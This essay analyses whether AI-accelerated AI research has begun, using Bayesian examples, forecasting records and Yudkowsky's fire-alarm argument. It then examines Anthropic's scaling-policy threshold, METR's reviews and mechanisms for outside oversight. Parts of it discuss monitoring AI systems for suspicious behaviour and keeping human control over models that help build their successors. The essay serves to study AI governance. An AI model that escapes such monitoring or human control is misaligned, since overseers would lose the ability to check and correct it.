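Noah Smith, an economics writer who published Naam's essay on his blog, wrote in November that he had grown sceptical of AI safety discussions' focus on whether recursive self-improvement is near and whether to slow AI down to prevent an explosion. One reason, which he had given when introducing Naam's essay, is that AI is already superhuman in many respects and improving fast, so the "AI of 2040 is going to look godlike" with or without an explosion.

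Smith is right that very capable AI would be a serious matter even if it arrived gradually, and a safety plan should work whether or not there is an intelligence explosion. Whether there is one still matters, mainly because it affects how much time there is to prepare. If very capable AI arrived in 2040 rather than 2027, there would be thirteen more years to write laws, test systems and retrain workers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that new weapons and AI-enabled autocracy would be harder to handle if the decisions about them came in rapid succession.

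The philosopher Dan Williams separates speed from direction more explicitly in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026). He describes a "superintelligence perspective" made up of three predictions: AI will soon automate AI research, this will quickly produce superintelligence, and superintelligence will transform the world shortly afterwards. He is sympathetic to sceptics who accept how fast AI is improving but doubt these predictions. One of their reasons is that extraordinary changes are rare, so a claim that the largest in history will happen within a few years needs very good evidence.

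Williams thinks that such doubts show, at most, that the predictions are wrong about speed and scale. In his view, AI may automate research more slowly than predicted and have more uneven abilities, but it is still developing in the direction its most excited observers describe. He finds none of the sceptical arguments he knows conclusive, so he wants public decisions to allow for the chance that the enthusiasts are right.

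That attitude seems sensible, but agreement on direction settles less than it appears to, because Kapoor and colleagues, who also think AI will transform society, already agree with much of the direction. Speed and direction also can't always be separated. In the example of Naam's feedback, improvements fade away if each leads to one a fifth as large, but grow without limit if each leads to a slightly larger one. People who disagree about the strength of the feedback therefore also disagree about where AI is heading.

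### A worked example with invented numbers

Bayes' rule can combine different kinds of evidence. We start with a probability for each reading, multiply it by how likely the evidence would be if that reading were true, and rescale the results so they add up to 100 percent. The likelihoods below are invented to show the method, and all the readings start with equal odds.

| | Under way | Still ahead | Normal technology |
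|---|---|---|---|
| **Starting probability** | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| **Chance of a doubling of progress at one company** | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| **Chance of no break in national statistics** | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| **The two chances multiplied** | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| **Resulting probability** | 48% | 38% | 14% |

Multiplying the chances assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent once we know which reading is true. That is reasonable here, since a faster pace at one laboratory would hardly show up in national statistics.

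The evidence from one company does most of the work. With the national statistics alone, "under way" would get only 23 percent and "normal technology" would lead with 41. It takes only small changes to the inputs to change the answer:

| Change to the example | Under way | Still ahead | Normal technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 48% | 38% | 14% |
| **Chance of a doubling if the transition is still ahead: 0.4 instead of 0.3** | 42% | 45% | 13% |
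| **Chance of a doubling if AI is a normal technology: 0.3 instead of 0.1** | 37% | 30% | 33% |
| **Chance of no break if the transition is under way: 0.8 instead of 0.5** | 59% | 30% | 11% |
| **Only a 70 percent chance that the pace really doubled** | 37% | 37% | 25% |
| **Starting probabilities of 10, 45 and 45 percent** | 17% | 61% | 23% |

Two of these changes seem fairer than the original numbers. Kapoor and colleagues expect capabilities to improve quickly, so a doubling at one company should not surprise them very much, and 0.1 is too low. If the early phase is mostly inside laboratories, we should see ordinary national statistics, so 0.5 is also too low. With both changes, "under way" returns to 48 percent, but "normal technology" rises to 27 percent and overtakes "still ahead".

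The last two rows of the table test the doubling and the starting probabilities. METR's estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when it included other developers' models, so doubt about the doubling is reasonable. The 70 percent row is a weighted average of the result with a doubling and the result without one (13, 36 and 52 percent). The last row applies Williams's point about rare events. Someone who starts with a 10 percent probability that a transition is under way ends up at only 17 percent on the same evidence.

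Most of the disagreement therefore comes from the starting probabilities and from how much people trust one measurement. Replying to an earlier essay by Naam, Hertling (2014) made a similar observation in *the singularity is still closer than it appears*. He compared the question to Drake's equation, which estimates the number of alien civilisations by multiplying factors that nobody knows precisely. Writing the numbers down lets two people find out which one they disagree about, though it can't remove the uncertainty.

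### Four ways to get the weighing wrong

Cotra, Mowshowitz, Smith and Williams all discuss METR's assessment, so their four articles count as one piece of evidence. The volume of code at Anthropic and its employees' estimates of their own productivity are only partly independent of that assessment, because they describe the same company in the same months. Treating them as a second, independent doubling would raise "under way" from 48 to 69 percent and lower "normal technology" to 3 percent.

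**People can choose indicators after seeing them.** Mowshowitz and Naam judge *AI 2027* by different measures, though each could have used the other's. Mowshowitz compares the scenario with Anthropic's progress on tests, and it looks too slow to him. Naam compares it with how AI performs in OpenAI's real work and finds that reality looks nothing like the scenario.

Suppose there are twenty independent indicators, and each has a 10 percent chance of looking striking if nothing has changed and a 30 percent chance if a transition has begun. A striking result on one indicator chosen beforehand is three times as likely if a transition has begun. But at least one of the twenty will look striking 88 percent of the time even if nothing has changed, so finding one by searching through them all is almost no evidence of a transition.

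**Trusting interested sources, or dismissing them outright.** A person's claim is evidence to the extent that they are more likely to make it if it is true than if it is false. If Clark had an 80 percent chance of announcing the singularity if it had begun and a 60 percent chance if it had not, his announcement should raise a 50 percent estimate to 57 percent. It would be evidence against the claim only if he were more likely to make it when it was false.

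An interest in the outcome can also bias a source in either direction. A company about to sell shares benefits from appearing to progress quickly, but it may prefer to appear slow if speed would bring new obligations or regulation. Anthropic's public risk report in August left out doubts in both directions. According to Brinsa, the private version said that AI's effect might exceed a factor of two, but also that its central estimate was more likely too high than too low.

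Outside evaluation helps even when the company controls what the public sees. METR kept the right to disclose whether Anthropic had removed information and whether METR's findings depended on it, so readers can at least tell which findings to trust less.

**Redefining the event.** In an earlier piece published by O'Reilly, Narayanan said that recursive self-improvement would follow the usual pattern of slow adoption. In July 2026 he said that his framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement. He may have honestly changed his mind, and he still denies that any laboratory milestone would suddenly end all jobs. But under the later wording, a sudden change caused by self-improving AI would no longer refute the framework.

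Believers do the same when they announce the singularity, a word that suggests runaway intelligence, and then defend the milder claim that research is getting faster. Clark stated his definition at the start of his lecture, which makes his claim easier to test than most.

### What the forecasting record adds

Past forecasts are a partial check on the starting probabilities. Williams describes a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI did so in July 2025. A forecaster who said 25 percent would have given that outcome about eleven times as much probability. Williams also says that Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario of AI's development up to 2026 has held up surprisingly well.

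The tournament is stronger evidence than Kokotajlo's scenario because its organisers chose the question and the forecasters before anyone knew the answer, whereas people now cite the scenario because it succeeded. If a hundred people had written scenarios in 2021, a few would look impressive today by luck. Still, his success and the superforecasters' failure are consistent with Cotra's experience in 2026, when her predictions about software turned out too cautious.

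Forecasts about the effects of AI have a different record. In 2016 Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would be better at reading scans within about five years. Five years later hospitals were still hiring radiologists. "The Triple Revolution" made a larger mistake of this kind in 1964, when it predicted that automation would leave the economy short of jobs. Musk's forecasts have been too early even about capabilities.

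Enthusiasts have therefore been better at predicting what AI would be able to do, at least in recent years, and sceptics have been better at predicting how soon it would change work. That record fits "still ahead" and "normal technology" well. It is only weak evidence against "under way", because nobody has a track record of predicting what happens when AI speeds up AI research. Smith recalls that Vinge expected the singularity between 2005 and 2030, so it is too early to call even the best-known forecast of it wrong.

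## Setting warning thresholds in advance and acting on them

People who start from different probabilities rarely change their minds at the same time, but they can agree in advance on what result should make them act. Anthropic tried this with AI research by defining "dramatic acceleration" in writing, and on 10 November 2026 it told investors that it had met the definition. The definition narrowed the disagreement but didn't end it, and Anthropic's policy requires less of it than a reader might expect.

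### Choosing the test before the result

A test chosen in advance makes it harder to pick a convenient baseline or index later, but only if its wording is clear. Anthropic's February 2026 threshold was unclear. It described AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic (2026) later acknowledged on its policy page that readers could take this to mean doubling the pace of progress or only doubling researchers' productivity. On 2 April it chose the pace of progress. Anthropic's staff had already estimated a fourfold productivity gain in March, so by their own figures the company had crossed the threshold if it meant productivity, but not if it meant progress. Doubled progress is the more natural reading, but the clarification would have been more reassuring if it had come before the staff survey.

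A company can also rewrite its own test. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal commentary on the February version of Anthropic's policy, an Anthropic employee expected some people to dislike the move away from "binding ourselves to the mast", meaning committing in advance to resist later temptation. The employee added that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy.

### The fire-alarm argument

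Yudkowsky made the best-known argument against waiting for an obvious sign in his October 2017 essay "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence". He drew on a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in forms. The smoke was reported by 75 percent of students who sat alone, but by only 10 percent of those who sat with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky thought people hold back because they fear looking foolish. Each person looks calm while checking whether the others are worried, so nobody appears worried. On this account, a fire alarm is useful mainly because it makes leaving socially acceptable, even for people who doubt there is a fire.

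Yudkowsky argued that no event would do this for advanced AI. Researchers had not agreed on any result that would mean it was close, and he didn't expect them to agree until very late. Even inventors can misjudge how near they are. Wilbur Wright recalled telling his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, and the brothers flew in 1903. The *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) of MIRI, the research institute Yudkowsky co-founded, quotes his conclusion that unless people act while they are still uncertain, they will, at best, act too late to help much.

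Katja Grace, founder of the research project AI Impacts, replied in her 2021 essay "Beyond fire alarms". She doubted that real alarms work as Yudkowsky described, because people often ignore them, or look for smoke and ask one another what is going on before they leave. She thought fear of embarrassment explained less of people's inaction than he supposed, and that evidence and open discussion could lead a group to act without any single alarm.

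The smoke experiment gives her some support. Many of the students who stayed said afterwards that they had taken the smoke for something harmless, such as steam. If their accounts are accurate, they stayed more because the actors' calm led them to misjudge the danger than because they were embarrassed to react to it, and better evidence might have been enough to make them act.

Events since then have partly supported both of them. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?*, an explainer, suggests that a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad could serve as an alarm if people widely agreed beforehand on what it would mean. There was no such agreement when AI reached gold-medal performance in July 2025, and the result settled nothing. The explainer lists chess, Go, the Turing test, art and driving as other milestones that machines have passed without most people concluding that general AI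 was imminent, so Yudkowsky has been right about this so far.

He seems less right about embarrassment. By September 2026 Hinton and Bengio were urging governments to act on a possible intelligence explosion, and Brinsa reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. No single event had made such concern respectable. Evidence also changed specialists' views, as Grace would expect. Mowshowitz writes that METR's November findings led many people to expect advanced AI sooner, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

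Yet concern has led to little restraint. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's share-listing filing to mean that Anthropic won't slow down alone and expects to lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to build better AI. A company in that position needs some assurance that its rivals will stop too, and a warning threshold provides it only if they have all agreed what to do when it is crossed.

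### Anthropic's definition and the rush of judgements

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, gives two ways to cross the threshold for automated AI research. One is for models to be able to replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is dramatic acceleration, which has three conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI, and twice as fast as the best pace it has seen without such help over at least three model generations.
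- Automation of research or engineering could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power.
- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration seems likely.

Progress is twice as fast when two years' worth happens in one. In the policy's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Two such years give an 81-fold gain, so the company would have to achieve about that much in one year, rather than the 18-fold gain that comes from doubling nine.

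Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares what Anthropic told investors in successive filings. With the other assessments from the same months, they make a confusing sequence:

| Date in 2026 | Source | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| **August** | Anthropic's public risk report | Research is faster, but by less than a factor of 2 |
| **2 November** | Anthropic's first amended filing | It "may imminently meet" the threshold |
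| **5 November** | METR's review | The July models had plausibly crossed it |
| **6 November** | Cotra | Anthropic appears to have crossed it already |
| **9 November** | Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met it, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| **10 November** | Anthropic's second amended filing | The company has met it |

Zinner points out that the last two judgements are compatible, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the company's overall pace and the models it expects to build. METR's view was also milder than it may look, since most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed the threshold by July. METR also agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low.

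In its original filing of 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not recognise a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later it added that this had happened before.

### Why people could still disagree

Under the policy, the baseline is the fastest sustained pace, but METR's baseline covers the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025. If the best three generations in that period improved 20 percent faster than the average, METR's estimate of 1.9 would fall to about 1.6. In its August report, Anthropic was also fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused its speed-up in 2025. If that faster pace lasted for three generations before AI helped much, it belongs in the baseline, and Anthropic's pace would have to double again from there. Cotra's reading is reasonable only if METR's baseline is close to the best earlier pace.

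Anthropic had also set the required speed without specifying how to measure it. Its policy refers to "aggregate capabilities", but the company admits that it can't yet say which evaluations will determine whether the threshold has been met. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, so two people could apply the same written threshold in good faith and reach opposite answers. Kinniment and colleagues warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure, which will make this problem worse.

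Attribution was less of a problem, because the policy requires only that AI's contribution be plausibly substantial. METR's guess that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration easily meets that standard. A stricter rule would have required proof, which nobody has, of what Anthropic's researchers would have achieved without AI.

The greatest obstacle for outsiders is that Anthropic based its decision on expectations. There is good reason to allow this, because test scores reveal a faster pace only after the research behind them is finished. In its review of the February risk report, METR had criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it, and had recommended reporting measures that would give earlier warning. But Anthropic removed forecasts for future models, among other evidence, from METR's public assessment.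 According to Zinner, the company doesn't specify in the filing which models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when.

Anthropic was also judging itself, since its risk assessments are approved by its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy. It had incentives both for and against making the announcement. But the announcement was in a securities filing, and it deserves more weight than a blog post would because a company that misleads investors in such a filing faces legal penalties. Still, Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, which is odd for a safety warning.

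### What Anthropic has to do now

Crossing the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop or slow down. The policy lists these plans:

- Complete ambitious research projects on defending its systems against the best-resourced attackers.
- Keep central logs of all critical AI development, and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems.
- Test Claude's behaviour systematically, partly by examining the model's internal workings.
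- Become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than all the outsiders in its bug-bounty programmes put together.
- Publish risk reports on this work, with review by at least one disinterested outside expert.

Some of this was under way long before November, including the security projects, which Anthropic had launched by April. The policy's recommendations for the whole industry are much more demanding. Under them, developers would make a strong case that no state could steal a model and use it to cause a catastrophe, and that even a company's own chief executive could not misuse one in that way. Anthropic says it can't commit to following these recommendations on its own, because if one careful developer paused, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

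It does promise to delay development and deployment as needed if it has, or will soon have, a model over the threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. It is unlikely to have that evidence with OpenAI and Google so close behind.

Anthropic may not even have to seek outside review yet. Review becomes compulsory when a heavily redacted risk report covers a model that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold. If the company as a whole has crossed it but no existing model has, the rule might not apply until a later model arrives. In the filing, Anthropic says only that it is evaluating the implications. *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (杨, 2026) reports that Anthropic wrote in its 2 November filing that it had no plans to let Claude design and build new frontier models without substantial human oversight, and that it was considering a policy update to preserve human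 control.

These modest consequences may have made it easier for Anthropic to declare the threshold met. A company that had to halt training at the same threshold would have a much stronger reason to choose a baseline that kept its figure just below 2.

### False alarms and late ones

METR's estimate of 1.9 has a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so the chance that Anthropic's pace has doubled is not far from even. The policy doesn't specify how sure the company must be. If the interval keeps the same proportions as the estimate rises, a company that waited until the whole interval lay above 2 would not act until the central estimate reached about 2.5. One that acted as soon as the interval included 2 would act at about 1.4. Waiting for 2.5 would avoid nearly all false alarms but might leave too little time to respond. Acting at 1.4 would give the company more time to prepare,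 but often the doubling would never come.

The table compares the two mistakes, using invented costs in arbitrary units. It assumes that precautions work if people take them in time.

| | No lasting acceleration | Acceleration, with time to respond later | Acceleration that reaches a point of no return before its effects show |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Take precautions now** | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Wait for clearer evidence** | 0 | 10 | 100 |

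If there will be time to respond later, precautions that sacrifice 2 units of value to prevent a loss of 10 are worth taking once the chance of acceleration exceeds 20 percent. If the point of no return would come first, the loss is 100 and the threshold falls to 2 percent. If precautions work only half the time, these thresholds double to 40 and 4 percent. Waiting usually has some value because the evidence improves, but better evidence is useless to people who can no longer change the outcome.

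This reasoning can justify too much, since a large enough imagined loss makes any precaution look worthwhile. False alarms also do harm that the table leaves out, such as making people ignore the next warning. So it makes sense to match the precaution to the probability. With 100 units at stake, giving up 0.2 units to keep better logs is worthwhile if the chance of disaster is above 0.2 percent, while giving up 30 units for a pause is worthwhile only if the chance is above 30 percent. Anthropic's policy suggests that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with milder precautions, and the confusion in November is a good argument for doing so.

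An alarm also has to leave time for the response. Suppose faster research takes six months to show up in test scores, outside reviewers need three months to confirm it, and better security takes a year to build. The acceleration then has to begin at least 21 months before the point of no return. At double the old pace, a company makes three and a half years of progress in that time. Nobody knows when the point of no return would come, which is a reason to start slow work, such as security, before the evidence is conclusive.

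### Who could hold the data

Anthropic promises in its policy to publish a risk report every three to six months. If AI progress doubled in speed, six months would bring what used to be a year's worth of progress, and a model could be helping to build its successor for much of that time before outsiders read about it. The company shares the unredacted reports with at least 200 employees, who can object if the public version leaves out too much but can't publish the missing evidence.

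Outside reviewers can check Anthropic's reasoning, but so far only on terms that Anthropic accepts. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic could veto their review or redact any part of it, but did neither. When Anthropic did remove evidence in November, METR could at least disclose the removal. The policy sets stricter rules for compulsory reviews. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the company may withhold information only when it must do so to comply with the law or protect its legal rights.

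Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust helps choose the company's board and can demand an outside review. Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report*, his commentary on the August report, that the trust had not done so. He has since supported a proposal for Congress to subpoena the company's data, which would not require the company's consent.

Statistical agencies, which already collect confidential business data, could also ask every large developer the same questions each quarter, such as how much computing power it uses for experiments and how much for training, so that no company could choose its own baseline. Publishing the answers would be awkward because there are so few leading developers. If a total covered only two firms, each could subtract its own figure and learn its rival's. An agency could instead publish rounded growth rates for the whole industry, but these would hide a speed-up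 at a single company.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would place government evaluators inside the companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). The evaluators could then see the detailed evidence without needing the companies to invite them. The Act would also let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow, so officials could act on what the evaluators found. Officials would first need a workable definition of AI-driven self-improvement. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, asks what should count, and a regulator would face the same arguments about baselines and indexes as Anthropic. The draft has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If Anthropic's pace has doubled and stays doubled, the company will make as much progress in those 18 months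 as it would have made in three years at its old pace.
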